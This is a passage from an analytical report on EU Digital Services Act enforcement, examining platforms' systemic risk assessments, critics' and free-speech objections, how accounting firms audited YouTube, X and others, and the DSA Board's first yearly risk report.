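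Companies could reasonably plead inexperience in the first round. The Commission had given them no general guidance, although industry and civil society had asked for it, and the Coordination Group accepted that the early rounds were a learning exercise. The 2025 assessments are a fairer test because the first group of platforms had until the end of August 2025 to complete them, about five months after the Coordination Group published its criticisms.

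ECNL found that the reports had become clearer but not much more informative. By the third round, every platform it studied except YouTube included a separate section on fundamental rights. More platforms admitted that automated moderation, which they use to reduce risks, can harm free expression. But none analysed this side effect rigorously, and none covered all the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. On privacy, YouTube mainly considered whether outsiders could obtain users' data and ignored its own use of that data to target advertising.

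The ratings in *From First to Second Iteration* are similar:

| Company | Attention to design | Breadth on civic discourse | Can outsiders assess the mitigations? | Openness about staff and consultation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Weak | Weak | Very weak | Weak |
| Google | Weak | Limited | Weak | Limited |
| LinkedIn | Limited | Weak | Weak | Limited |
| TikTok | Limited | Weak | Weak | Weak |
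| X | Limited | Limited | Weak | Weak |

No company scored above "limited", the middle grade on a scale that runs up to "very strong". X did better than its peers at recognising that people may censor themselves or see only views they already hold. LinkedIn considered whether its design could make harm worse, but largely concluded that its professional focus kept the risk down. A low grade does not prove a breach of the law, because the two groups wanted some things that Article 34 does not mention, such as measurements of the variety of political content users see.

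A lack of guidance is a poor excuse in this area. In its April 2024 guidelines on election risks, the Commission called on platforms to adapt their recommender systems to reduce the spread of content that threatens elections. More than a year later, the two groups still found no figures on amplification. Recommending measures does not seem to be enough to make companies report whether those measures work.

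Companies changed some safeguards soon after listing them. In 2023, X named its blocking feature as a protection against gender-based violence. In 2024, it let blocked accounts see the public posts of people who had blocked them. Meta relaxed its rules on hateful conduct in January 2025, weeks after publishing reports that described its strong policies against online abuse of women. Digital Watch's *US platforms signal political shift in DSA risk reports* records that several American companies also reworded their 2025 assessments of hate speech, misinformation and diversity after political changes in the United States.

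### The objection from free speech

Other critics worry that companies that take the duties seriously may hide or delete lawful posts. Much of the content that could harm civic discourse, public health or well-being is lawful, and a company that must reduce these risks or face a large fine may decide that removing it is safest.

Del Campo, Zara and Álvarez Ugarte (2025), in *Reclaiming Human Rights for Platform Governance*, argue that this amounts to state interference with speech, even though a private company carries it out. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a state may restrict expression only through a law precise enough for people to foresee its consequences. The restriction must also serve a legitimate aim and be necessary. They think a duty to reduce undefined "systemic risks" fails the precision requirement, and they want the Commission to publish a working definition.

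The law professor Martin Husovec has suggested that platforms should deal with lawful but risky content only through measures that don't depend on what a post says, such as a cap on how often anyone can forward a message. Del Campo and colleagues agree that the Commission may not demand more than this, but believe that even these neutral measures need strict scrutiny. A government can replace car lanes with cycle lanes to discourage driving, but restricting speech needs a stronger justification because speaking, unlike a fast commute, is a fundamental right.

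In *The European Commission's Approach to DSA Systemic Risk is Concerning*, Barata and Calvet-Bademunt (2023) pointed out that the Commission, which applies the pressure, is a political body, unlike the independent regulators that apply the DSA nationally. They criticised a 2023 Commission report on Russian disinformation for treating "anything published" by Kremlin-aligned accounts as a potential systemic risk, even if the account holders had no connection with the Russian state. In 2024 the commissioner Thierry Breton warned Elon Musk, the owner of X, about harmful content before Musk broadcast a conversation with Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate.

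The Commission replies that nothing in the DSA obliges a platform to remove lawful content. It also told campaigners that the law is "content agnostic", according to *EU ignores free speech concerns in review of censorial Digital Services Act* (2025) by ADF International, a Christian legal advocacy group. ADF International answered that platforms respond to the Commission's pressure whether or not officials delete anything themselves. The Commission is right about the text of the DSA, but Breton's warning shows that an official can apply pressure without a legal order.

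Article 35 requires companies to consider how each mitigation affects fundamental rights, but they do not report how many lawful posts it removes or hides, so outsiders cannot tell how much lawful speech the duties have suppressed. Both groups of critics would benefit from those figures, but they disagree about what to do next. Liberties and the European Partnership for Democracy want platforms to address polarisation and other lawful harms, which is the expansion that Del Campo and colleagues fear. Changes such as a limit on endless scrolling avoid part of this conflict because they apply regardless of what a post says.

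### Who decides what counts as a risk?

Better figures would not settle disagreements about which harms to count. *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act*, an article in the *Weizenbaum Journal*, uses disinformation as its main example. Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA do not mention disinformation, and the recitals mention it only as an example. Yet it became a central concern of the Commission's early guidance and the subject of the first official code of conduct under the DSA, in February 2025. Researchers still disagree about how common disinformation is, whether it changes political behaviour and whether fact-checking helps.

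The article attributes the consensus to years of discussion among officials, journalists, academics and campaigners. Once they had agreed to call disinformation a risk, the remaining questions looked technical, and experts could work on measuring and reducing it. But public distrust of politicians may have other causes, some of them justified, and a programme against disinformation lets politicians avoid discussing them. Large companies have an advantage in such discussions because they hold the data and can give access or money to groups whose views suit them.

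The assessments may dwell on bad actors partly because few people will defend a foreign propaganda network, and removing one costs a platform little revenue. Even the TikTok case depends on a judgment about what counts as harm. The company can measure how many minutes a teenager spends on the app, but no measurement determines how many are too many, or whether parents, the company or the state should decide.

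According to the article, outsiders still have some influence. It uses the accounting scholar Michael Power's idea of "secondary risk", the danger to an organisation that others will judge its risk management inadequate. If campaigners show that a platform silences a minority, the company may be fined under the DSA, so a harm to users also becomes a risk to the company. But campaigners still depend on the companies for much of the evidence they need.

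## What did the independent audits test and conclude?

Outside critics had to work from what the companies published, but auditors had a legal right to see the companies' data, enter their premises and have questions answered. The auditors could therefore, in principle, have checked whether a safeguard for teenagers changed how teenagers used an app.

Three large accounting firms, EY, KPMG and Deloitte, did 17 of the first 19 audits. EY did at least nine, covering Google's five services, Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest and Snapchat. KPMG audited TikTok, and Deloitte audited LinkedIn. Wikipedia and X chose other firms, and X hired FTI Consulting. X was the only service to change auditor for the second round, according to the DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025).

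### Testing controls and testing outcomes

Suppose a platform must promptly tell users what it decided about a post they reported, and a manager reviews a list of overdue replies every week. The weekly review is a control, meaning an internal check meant to keep the company compliant. An auditor can test the control by checking whether it is well designed and whether the manager did it all year. If so, the auditor infers that users generally got their replies. In substantive testing, the auditor instead samples reported posts and checks whether and when each user got a reply. Many audits test controls for part of an obligation and samples for the rest.

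Testing controls is sensible for a service that makes millions of decisions. Zornetta's *Beyond Self-Reporting* (2026) compares it to a bank audit, in which auditors examine the procedures for monitoring suspicious activity and do not review every transaction. But financial auditors have standards that took decades to develop, and their clients are used to keeping the necessary records. Most platforms were not used to keeping such records. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2025) found that 79.5 per cent of first-round audit procedures were substantive or mixed, and attributed this partly to the platforms' short preparation time.

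The samples could be small. In Google's *Independent Audit on YouTube* (2024), EY usually treated an error rate of more than 5 per cent as a failure. Where it relied on several controls, or on a control plus other tests, it sampled as few as 25 items from any population larger than 250. Where it could rely on only one control or none, it either increased the sample, for example to 60, or did additional tests. When it found one error that it considered random, it tested at least 15 more items. If 5 per cent of a platform's replies were late, a random sample of 25 would still contain no late replies about 28 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent for a sample of 60. The smaller sample is therefore weak evidence by itself, and the audit's conclusions depend heavily on the other tests.

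An auditor can do substantive testing without doing substantive review. For example, confirming that every risk in a risk assessment has a severity score is a substantive test, but it is still process review because it doesn't check whether the scores are right.

### The results of two rounds

The best overall figures come from KPMG, which has published a benchmark study of each round. KPMG is one of the auditors, so it is not a neutral observer. Koen Klein Tank, a contact for the second study, leads the firm's DSA audit work worldwide and chairs an industry working group that drafts model audit reports. Anyone can check KPMG's counts against the published reports. Its main advice, that platforms need more internal controls and better documentation, deserves more caution because following this advice would also make audits easier.

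The table combines figures from the first study with those in KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), which covers 23 services and restates some of the first-year results.

| Percentage of conclusions | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All obligations, first round | 72 | 17 | 11 | Not counted |
| All obligations, second round | 79 | 15 | 6 | Not counted |
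| Article 34(1), assessing risks, second round | 32 | 45 | 5 | 18 |
| Article 35(1), reducing risks, second round | 30 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| Overall opinion, first round | 0 | 5 | 84 | 11 |
| Overall opinion, second round | 4 | 4 | 83 | 9 |

Positive conclusions rose and negative ones nearly halved, which probably reflects some real improvement, since companies had another year to write procedures and fix faults the first auditors found. But the percentages for all obligations add up to 100 without a "no conclusion" category, so they evidently leave out obligations on which auditors could not reach a conclusion. The second round also included four new services, and one of them, the pornography site Stripchat, raised the average by receiving positive conclusions on everything.

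Companies did much worse on risk assessment than on the average duty. The percentages for Article 34(1) represent seven positive conclusions, ten positive with comments, one negative and four cases without a conclusion. Even without those four, which the overall figures also exclude, only 39 per cent of the conclusions were fully positive, compared with 79 per cent for all duties. Companies did far better on Article 34(3), which requires them to keep the supporting documents for three years, at 87 per cent. An auditor can confirm that a company has kept its files much more easily than that it has judged its risks well.

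The comments on Articles 34 and 35 mostly concerned procedure. In the first round, auditors often found that companies had no formal process for assessing risks, or lacked training and written procedures. In the second round, they asked for better documentation, especially of how new products affect risk, and for clearer links between mitigations and measurable controls. KPMG thought there were so many comments because the two articles are broad and subjective, and that more guidance was needed.

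### Why nearly every service failed overall

A service can do well on nearly every duty and still receive a negative overall opinion, because a single negative conclusion is enough. Audits cover dozens of duties, and EY reached separate conclusions on 65 for YouTube. If each of 65 duties independently had a 6 per cent chance of a negative conclusion, only about 2 per cent of services would avoid one. The true share is higher because failures cluster in badly prepared companies.

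EY called its opinion on YouTube "qualified (negative)". In ordinary auditing, a qualified opinion means the company complied except for listed matters, while an adverse opinion means it failed more generally. The DSA's categories do not distinguish the two. EY's second audit of the Google Play app store, published by Google (2025), also ended with a qualified opinion that counts as negative.

The failures were often in duties where an auditor can count mistakes. In the second round, 43 per cent of reports had a negative conclusion on Article 16(5), up from 15 per cent a year earlier. This article requires platforms to tell people promptly what they decided about reported content and how to challenge the decision. Negative conclusions on the transparency of recommender systems fell to zero. However, one auditor gave a service a negative conclusion on manipulative design because of its infinite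 scroll and time-limited offers.

KPMG's counts for the first round seem to conflict. *From regulation to reality* (van Rietschoten, van Beemdelust and Klein Tank, December 2024) counted 18 negative reports out of 19, while the 2026 benchmark gives 84 per cent, or 16. Probably 18 reports contained at least one negative conclusion, but two of these had no overall opinion. *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten, 2026) supports the count of 18, stating that every report except Wikipedia's included negative conclusions. The 2025 benchmark, however, had named three services with an overall disclaimer or no opinion: AliExpress, Facebook and Instagram. KPMG probably reclassified AliExpress as negative later, since it had described some of these results as a "(Negative) Disclaimer".

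Some overall results depended more on the auditor's approach than on the company. In the second round, according to KPMG, X had no negative conclusion on any single duty but received a negative overall opinion because the Commission had so many open investigations. For the same reason, the auditor of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion. Wikipedia went from no negative conclusions to the highest share of any service. Its auditor gave one opinion per article of the law, and KPMG applied that opinion to every duty in the article, so a single failure could count several times.

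The second benchmark has no results for Temu or the pornography site XNXX because neither had published an audit report by December 2025. They were not necessarily late. The Commission designated Temu on 31 May 2024, so on the timetable of the first 19 services its report was due around the end of December 2025, and XNXX had until about February 2026.

### How EY audited YouTube's risk assessment

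Google's managers stated in writing that YouTube had complied with the DSA, apart from listed exceptions. EY then tested that statement for the period from 28 August 2023 to 31 May 2024.

Article 34(1) requires a company to assess its risks "diligently". YouTube's benchmark for diligence was its own "playbook", an internal document describing how it assesses systemic risks. EY therefore checked whether the playbook fitted the DSA and whether YouTube had followed it. It examined:

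- meeting invitations, agendas and slides, to see whether the right people had reviewed the method and the results;
- minutes, to see whether senior managers had spent enough time on risk;
- the assessment itself, to see whether it covered the four risk groups and considered the severity and probability of each risk;
- the scoring criteria and the reasons for the scores, with further questions to staff where necessary;
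- summaries of outsiders' views, attendance records and blog posts about events, as evidence that YouTube had tested its assumptions with affected groups;
- emails showing that the Commission had received the assessment on time;
- code, documentation and performance dashboards for a moderation system and a recommender system.

Most of this is process review. An attendance record shows that an expert on child safety attended a meeting, but not whether YouTube raised a score because of what the expert said. EY's technical work had similar limits. EY checked that the recommender system's main parameters matched Google's public description, that the system took account of users' choices and that YouTube monitored its performance. In its work on Article 34, EY described no test of, for example, what the system recommended to a 14-year-old.

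EY's review of the risk scores was the part of the audit that came closest to testing substance. EY read YouTube's reasons for the severity and probability of each risk, found the assessment appropriate, and gave YouTube a "positive with comments" conclusion on Article 34(1). But it also recommended that YouTube document its reasons in enough detail for an auditor to reproduce a rating, which suggests that EY could not reproduce at least some of the ratings from the records it had.

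EY also had little evidence when it checked whether YouTube had assessed new features before launching them. The company's policy for deciding which features needed an assessment dated from 7 February 2024, more than five months into the audit period. Managers told EY that they had launched nothing likely to have a critical impact on the risks. EY asked them about a sample of new features and accepted their explanations. It then recommended that YouTube keep evidence of its analysis of new features.

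The conclusion on Article 35(1), which covers mitigations, is harder to defend. By the end of the audit period, YouTube had not finished validating any of the improved mitigations it had planned in response to its first assessment. EY therefore marked two of its three criteria as not applicable: whether the mitigations were reasonable, proportionate and effective, and whether YouTube had considered their impact on fundamental rights. EY checked that YouTube had chosen a measure for each risk that YouTube's playbook said needed one, and that staff were following up on the plans. Its conclusion was "positive", without comments. A reader who saw only that word would reasonably think EY had found YouTube's safeguards effective.

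Auditors differed in how they treated duties that could not yet be tested. KPMG noted that Zalando's auditor gave a disclaimer on such duties, including cooperation with dispute settlement bodies, because the Commission had not yet published a list of those bodies. Other auditors left similar duties out of scope or gave a positive conclusion if the company had prepared as far as it could, so Zalando's results look worse than those of companies in much the same position.

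EY had some good reasons to focus on the documents. The DSA has no scale for severity, and 2024 was everyone's first attempt. Checking the process also produced useful criticism, since a company that cannot explain its score may not have thought much about it. But the problem persisted into the second round of audits. Google's response, the *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025), again lists recommendations on Articles 34(1) and 34(2).

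### Different tests for the same rule

Two comparisons of first-round audits covered rules narrower than Article 34. These rules should be easier to audit consistently because they require a specific feature or prohibit a specific practice.

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) studied EY's audits of YouTube, Facebook and Instagram and KPMG's audit of TikTok. For three rules on algorithms, it compared the methods, evidence, definitions and conclusions across the four platforms.

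One rule gives users control over recommender systems. EY compared YouTube's recommendations before and after changing the settings. On Facebook and Instagram, it checked that the options existed and were easy to reach, which does not show that they work. KPMG said it lacked the evidence to determine whether TikTok's options had worked throughout the audit period, because it could not assess all the changes to the system.

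Another rule bans advertising based on profiling when a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor. YouTube estimates users' ages with a model, which EY reported classified users with "reasonable accuracy", though EY gave no figure. For Meta's two services, "reasonable certainty" meant the age users had stated. Meta showed no advertisements to users it identified as minors, which is a strong safeguard but doesn't cover children who claim to be adults.

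The last rule bans advertisers from targeting people by sensitive characteristics such as health or religion. EY found that YouTube let advertisers choose only from a list of permitted targeting options. For Meta, EY cited contracts that made the advertiser responsible for the data. KPMG tested whether TikTok blocked advertisements containing forbidden keywords. None of these checks could detect an advertiser who targeted people with a sensitive characteristic indirectly, for instance through an innocuous interest that most of them share.

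Solarova and colleagues noticed that TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditor admitted the limits of its evidence, while the other platforms received positive ones despite similar difficulties. If this is typical, platforms get worse results when their auditors are candid about weak evidence. But the pattern comes from only four audits, KPMG's of TikTok and three by EY, and the researchers could not see the confidential annexes, where EY may have given more detail.

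They would supplement these audits with tests that simulate users. For example, automated accounts posing as people aged 14 to 17 and 18 to 25 could watch videos on the same topics for 20 days, and researchers could then compare the advertisements shown to each group. This would produce evidence about what the system does. They would conclude that a platform profiles minors if the younger accounts do not see significantly fewer advertisements related to their interests. That result would not be enough to show profiling, because a platform may show an advertisement for a game beside a gaming video without knowing anything about the viewer. The researchers acknowledge that such tests are technically demanding, rather artificial and hard to replicate.

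In *DSA Audits*, Annabell compared eight audits of the same duty. Article 26(2) requires platforms to let users declare that a post is commercial and to show that declaration to others. The duty matters most for influencers, whose paid recommendations can look like personal ones. Annabell listed the procedures in each audit report and compared some of the findings with the platforms' documentation.

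All eight platforms passed, although the only procedure common to all the audits was asking managers or other responsible staff how the system worked. Seven platforms had a tool for labelling posts, and the auditors of all seven looked at how users reach it. Only five audits checked whether the label was visible to other people, which is half of what the article requires. Deloitte's audit of LinkedIn was the only one to disclose a sample size, which was one video. EY's audit of Pinterest did not mention the "paid partnership" label that Pinterest promotes to influencers. Even EY's five audits varied considerably in detail.

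The platforms may all have complied, since Article 26(2) does not specify how prominent or accessible the tool must be. But Annabell's earlier research found the tools on Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube hard to find or see, and the uniform result does not reflect this.

The audits led to some improvements. EY noticed that people could label videos they uploaded through YouTube's website but not through its mobile app, and YouTube agreed to add the function. FTI Consulting recommended that X introduce a proper label for commercial posts instead of relying on hashtags such as #ad. X refused, arguing in part that the auditor had already found it compliant.

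## What could the audit firms not do, by their own account?

The audit firms stated the limits of their work in their reports. They left the interpretation of the law to their clients, gave no assurance about algorithms, and usually gave no conclusion on a duty that the Commission was investigating. The lawyer Daniel Holznagel objected to all three limits in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*. The firms have a reasonable defence for relying on their clients' definitions, but a weaker one for not giving conclusions on duties under investigation.

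### Interpreting the law

Under its contract for the Facebook audit, EY would not provide "opinions of legal interpretation". EY's report made Meta responsible for interpreting the law and defining ambiguous terms. For its audit criteria, EY copied the text of each DSA article and added Meta's definition if there was one. For example, the DSA requires platforms to handle complaints in a "timely" manner, which Meta defined as within 72 hours. Holznagel found no instance in the Facebook audit where EY itself interpreted the DSA or called one of Meta's definitions inadequate.

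BDO, which audited X in 2025, worked in much the same way. In BDO's *X’s Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025), X is responsible for interpretations and benchmarks, and the audit criteria are the text of the law.

The firms' caution comes partly from their professional rules. BDO followed ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance on matters other than past financial statements. Under this standard, an auditor compares a subject with a set of criteria, and must first check that the criteria are suitable, meaning relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Criteria are reliable if different auditors would reach reasonably consistent results from the same facts.

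Two auditors with the same records should agree on whether a company "answers complaints within 72 hours." It is much harder for them to agree on whether its mitigations are "reasonable, proportionate and effective." Unless someone specifies how much harm a measure must prevent, one auditor could pass a platform and another could fail it on identical evidence. Their conclusions would then depend partly on their own opinions, and a reader could not tell what standard the platform had met.

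The standard presumes that criteria laid down in law are suitable unless something indicates otherwise, so auditors can naturally start by copying an article of the law. But the copied text still contains vague words such as "diligently". A client can define such a word precisely, though this makes the criterion somewhat less neutral. Meta, for example, decided that a user posts manifestly illegal content "frequently" after seven infringements in a year, and the first penalty is a 24-hour block limited by location. Any auditor can apply that rule consistently, but Holznagel thought it surprisingly generous to offenders.

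Holznagel argues that the DSA itself is the standard, and that an auditor cannot assess compliance with a law without deciding what it requires. Audit criteria must draw on the company's benchmarks, but he reads this rule as covering only compatible measurements, not the meaning of the law. Otherwise, the auditor would be checking compliance with the company's interpretation. Auditors would sometimes disagree, as lower courts do, but he expects their disagreements to help clarify what the law requires.

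Auditors had asked for common standards before the Commission finished its 2024 regulation on audits. During the consultation, the audit firm Mazars (2023) recommended harmonising audit processes and benchmarks. According to Zornetta, the Commission deliberately left definitions and methods open. That makes the Commission partly responsible for auditors turning to their clients.

But EY could have applied Meta's definition of "frequently" and still noted in a "positive with comments" conclusion that it seemed lenient. The firms' reasons therefore explain why they used their clients' definitions, but not why they so rarely criticised those definitions.

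This silence can hide a practical problem. Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling. Campaigners complained that Facebook and Instagram did not remember a user's choice of this feed. EY did not mention the complaint, and Holznagel suspects this is because EY never asked whether the law requires the choice to be effective.

### Algorithms

In its YouTube audit, EY declined to give "any form of assurance" on the design, operation and monitoring of algorithmic systems. KPMG's audit of TikTok and Deloitte's of LinkedIn contain similar statements. EY explained that algorithms may not always work as intended and may reproduce their programmers' biases.

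Holznagel calls this a white flag, because the possibility that an algorithm misbehaves is a reason to examine it. The DSA also requires auditors to have technical expertise. It requires them to test algorithms only when they have reasonable doubts, but outside evidence can create those doubts. Given the research, journalism and whistleblowers' accounts about recommender systems, he does not see how an auditor could have no doubts.

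EY's statement is narrower than it first appears. EY did examine parts of YouTube's algorithms, including code, where it thought this necessary to judge compliance. It can reasonably refuse to guarantee that a recommender system will always work properly, and that refusal matters little for a rule that requires YouTube to describe the system's main parameters.

It matters a great deal for Articles 34 and 35, which concern the effects of a platform's design. An auditor needs some view of what YouTube recommends to teenagers to tell whether the company has correctly rated the risk those recommendations pose. Holznagel has the better argument on this point.

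BDO also warned more generally that risk assessments involve judgment, may miss unprecedented events, and can produce materially different results depending on which acceptable benchmark the company selects. These warnings are all correct, and an auditor could respond to the last by recalculating a few ratings with different benchmarks and reporting how much they changed.

The firms' stated limits also don't explain why they tested ordinary features so lightly. EY said it inspected "a submission" through Facebook's reporting tool to check whether the platform confirms receipt of reports of illegal content. Holznagel points out that testers under an earlier German law on social networks sent platforms enough reports to measure how they responded. Auditors could do the same without interpreting the DSA or vouching for an algorithm.

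### Duties under investigation

EY gave no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's duties because of the Commission's investigations, and KPMG gave none on six of TikTok's. Both sets included the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. The auditors of Instagram and AliExpress also disclaimed an opinion on those duties.

EY, KPMG, Deloitte and BDO all belong to the European Contact Group, a coalition of audit firms. According to the DSA Observatory, the group published a position paper advising auditors to withhold a conclusion, in many cases, on a duty already under investigation. The group explained that the Commission may hold important evidence the auditor has not seen.

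Under ISAE 3000, an auditor needs sufficient evidence as well as suitable criteria. BDO said it lacked documents explaining why the Commission had opened proceedings against X and what benchmarks the Commission was using. BDO concluded that it could not identify every risk of non-compliance or design adequate tests.

Holznagel replies that nothing in Article 37 explicitly allows an auditor to skip a duty because a regulator is investigating it. He also rejects several defences the firms might have raised. A company may remove confidential passages from the published report, but the auditor must still do the work. Lack of cooperation was not the problem, since EY wrote that Meta had cooperated fully. Protection against self-incrimination is weak for companies, and the auditors did not invoke it.

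Article 37(5) allows for cases where an auditor is unable to give an opinion, and requires the auditor to explain why. Withholding a conclusion is therefore not unlawful in itself. The question is whether the auditor really lacked enough evidence.

The firms' answer is unconvincing. An auditor has a legal right to the company's data and can draw conclusions from what it finds. The firms' reasoning would rule out almost every conclusion, because the Commission might hold contrary evidence about any duty, even one it has not begun to investigate. A firm can also state the limits of its knowledge, as FTI Consulting, X's first auditor, did in X's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024). FTI reached conclusions on duties under investigation and added that it did not intend to prejudge the Commission's proceedings.

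The firms' point about criteria is stronger, because the Commission had not said what it would accept as a diligent risk assessment. An auditor's conclusion can also differ from the Commission's. FTI gave X's public ad archive a "positive with comments" conclusion, and in December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because of that archive.

The DSA Observatory suspects that the firms' unstated motive is fear of legal liability after such a clash. BDO's report does exclude, as far as the law allows, responsibility to anyone but X, but such clauses are common in audit reports.

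Whatever the motive, the practice removes independent scrutiny from the duties that the Commission most suspects have been breached. Holznagel thinks an open investigation should instead give the auditor reasonable doubts and therefore lead to more testing.

### FTI, BDO and X

The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023, partly over its management of systemic risks. FTI began auditing X in March 2024 and finished in August. It was the only auditor in the first round to give negative conclusions on Articles 34 and 35.

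FTI gave X a negative conclusion on Article 34(2), which sets out the factors a company must consider when it assesses a risk. X had not clearly examined how its recommender systems, content moderation or advertising affected each risk. X said it had assessed its data practices separately, but FTI never saw that assessment. X also treated its policy of restricting the reach of some posts, instead of removing them, purely as a safeguard. FTI wanted X to consider that leaving the posts up might create risks too.

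FTI also examined how X scored the risk of illegal goods being sold. X listed five hazards and five safeguards without connecting them, then halved the risk score. FTI found no explanation for the reduction. This review was at least partly substantive, because FTI questioned whether X's evidence supported its rating.

FTI reached a negative conclusion on Article 35(1) largely because X had not measured whether its safeguards worked. X's only measure was the volume of prohibited content that its systems had missed and users had reported. After several discussions, FTI wrote that methods for measuring effectiveness "did not seem to be understood or regarded as relevant".

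FTI also described limits on its work. X's claims of commercial or legal privilege reduced the evidence available in some areas, and some of what X supplied was redacted. FTI could not interview staff it needed to question about safeguards, and it did not receive the documents supporting the risk assessment despite asking for them several times.

FTI was more willing to criticise than the other auditors, but its report was not especially rigorous. Under audit criteria, it listed sources of evidence, such as interviews and internal documents, instead of a standard that X had to meet. It called X "non-compliant" with Article 34(1) for finishing its assessment late, yet gave a "positive with comments" conclusion, which is supposed to mean the company complied. It also found the assessment logical under Article 34(1) but insufficiently robust under Article 34(2). FTI cited information-security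 auditing standards but not ISAE 3000. It defined reasonable assurance as "a level of comfort short of a guarantee", which is looser than the high level the regulation requires.

X declined, in its *Audit Implementation Report* (2024), to act on FTI's recommendations about Articles 34(2) and 35(1). It argued that the law's meaning was uncertain and that FTI's findings might conflict with the Commission's eventual decision, so it would wait. It entered "Not applicable" under alternative measures. It did act on some less contentious recommendations, for instance by repairing links on its contact pages.

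X had a better argument about age checks. FTI wanted strong age verification, but the DSA's rules on protecting minors do not require a platform to process additional personal data to find out whether a user is a minor, as FTI acknowledged elsewhere in its report. The exchange shows why firms avoid interpreting the law, since a client may dispute their reading. But it also supports Holznagel, because it made a real legal disagreement visible to the Commission and the public.

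X then replaced FTI with BDO. The two firms' conclusions on some of the same duties were quite different:

| Duty | FTI, August 2023 to August 2024 | BDO, August 2024 to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting minors, Article 28(1) | Negative | Positive or positive with comments |
| Assessing systemic risks, Article 34(1) | Positive with comments | No conclusion |
| Considering the factors behind them, Article 34(2) | Negative | No conclusion |
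| Keeping supporting documents, Article 34(3) | No conclusion | Positive |
| Reducing systemic risks, Article 35(1) | Negative | No conclusion |

BDO withheld conclusions on ten duties because of the Commission's proceedings. It said its overall opinion would otherwise have been "positive with comments", which means it found no breach in any duty on which it reached a conclusion. It reached a conclusion on the protection of minors, for example, where X had refused FTI's main recommendation. X may have improved in other ways, or the two firms may have applied different standards.

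Two of BDO's positive conclusions are hard to accept as written. One is that X had preserved its risk assessment for at least three years after completing it. X completed its first assessment in September 2023, less than two years before the end of the audit period. BDO may have seen a policy or setting that would keep the document for three years, but it could not have observed X keeping it that long.

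BDO also found that X's audit implementation report set out measures to address any non-compliance the previous audit had identified. But in the report due during BDO's audit period, X declined to act on two negative conclusions and listed no alternatives.

X had little to do in response to BDO's audit. X's follow-up report (2025) lists ten "positive with comments" entries, none with a recommendation. X stressed that BDO reached no conclusion on some duties because of circumstances beyond X's control, and repeated BDO's statement that the overall opinion would otherwise have been better. BDO had not tested those duties, so its audit did not establish whether X had corrected the faults FTI found in X's risk assessment.

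### An auditor of the company's choice

The DSA limits how long a company can keep an auditor, but it did not stop X from dropping one after a single critical report. X could predict how BDO would treat the disputed duties before hiring it, because EY and KPMG had already withheld conclusions for other clients and BDO belonged to the group that recommended the practice. X did not need to pressure BDO. The rules on auditors' independence do not address this, because they cover business ties and fees, not a firm's known approach to the law.

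The DSA Observatory infers from the sequence of events that X changed auditors for this reason, but cost or a poor working relationship could also explain the change. It is also uncertain whether FTI was right, because the Commission had not decided the risk-management part of its case by December 2025.

Services did not generally leave auditors that had criticised them. Only two of the 19 services in the first round changed auditors for the second. One was AliExpress, whose previous auditor, KPMG, had given no conclusion on its management of systemic risks, so AliExpress was not leaving an auditor that had found against it on that subject.

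However, the fact that 17 services kept their auditors is weak evidence that those auditors were independent. None had received a negative conclusion on Articles 34 or 35, so they had little reason to switch auditors over those articles. Only one auditor gave such conclusions, and one client replaced it, so nobody can calculate how often audit firms lose contracts for criticizing clients. Experiments that change who pays the auditor are better evidence on that question.

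Choosing auditors differently would not by itself have filled the gaps in X's second audit. If the Commission had assigned an auditor at random from the European Contact Group's members, that firm would probably have followed the same advice. The Commission could address the advice directly by telling the firms whether it accepts disclaimers of opinion on duties under investigation, but according to the DSA Observatory it had not done so by December 2025.

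## How have regulators judged the assessments?

The audit firms mostly declined to say whether a company had judged its risks correctly, which left the question to the regulators. The Board surveys all the very large platforms once a year but has avoided evaluating any of them. The Commission investigates individual companies. Companies have therefore had to learn what counts as an adequate assessment from the Commission's cases, especially its 2026 fines on the marketplaces Temu and AliExpress.

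### The Board's yearly reports

The Board's first yearly report on the most prominent risks came out on 18 November 2025, more than two years after the first companies finished their assessments. The Board drew on the companies' own publications, such as risk assessments, transparency reports and responses to audits, and on studies and submissions from academics and civil society groups.

The result was a list of reported dangers. Scott (2025), in *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*, picked out child abuse material, covert foreign influence during elections, counterfeit toys and unregulated medical products. Companies and campaigners also worried that recommender systems promote harmful posts to keep people engaged. The Board added that platforms can damage free expression by moderating too much. Scott read this as a reply to the US government's criticism of the DSA as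 censorship. Scott also noted that regulators still depended on the companies to flag problems.

Watolla (2026) argued in *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* that the Board had summarised the claims of companies and campaigners without examining them. The Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin published this critique in April 2026. The Board often attributed a risk to "several" platforms and civil society groups without naming them, so readers cannot tell which services have the problem. It listed the companies' mitigations but did not consider whether they were reasonable, proportionate or effective, which is the test in Article 35. It also named no best practices, although the law asks for them.

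The assessments contain enough material for a more probing report. In 2024 Facebook rated the risk before safeguards at tier 5 for child abuse material, tier 4 for hate speech and tier 2 for intellectual property infringement, where a higher tier means a greater risk. After safeguards, it rated all three at tier 2. Pinterest, which scores severity and probability on four levels, rated illegal content as a medium risk before safeguards and a low risk after them. Watolla sets out these ratings to show how hard it is to compare platforms. The Board could have asked Meta why its safeguards lower the risk from child abuse material by three tiers but leave the risk from intellectual property infringement unchanged, or at least pointed out that the companies use different scales.

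One of Watolla's objections seems mistaken. The Board wrote that it did not present "an overview of risks that would have materialised", and Watolla concluded that it had covered only harms that had already happened. The sentence more naturally means that the Board listed possible harms without trying to establish which had occurred. That is also a weakness, because such a list does not show how common the harms are.

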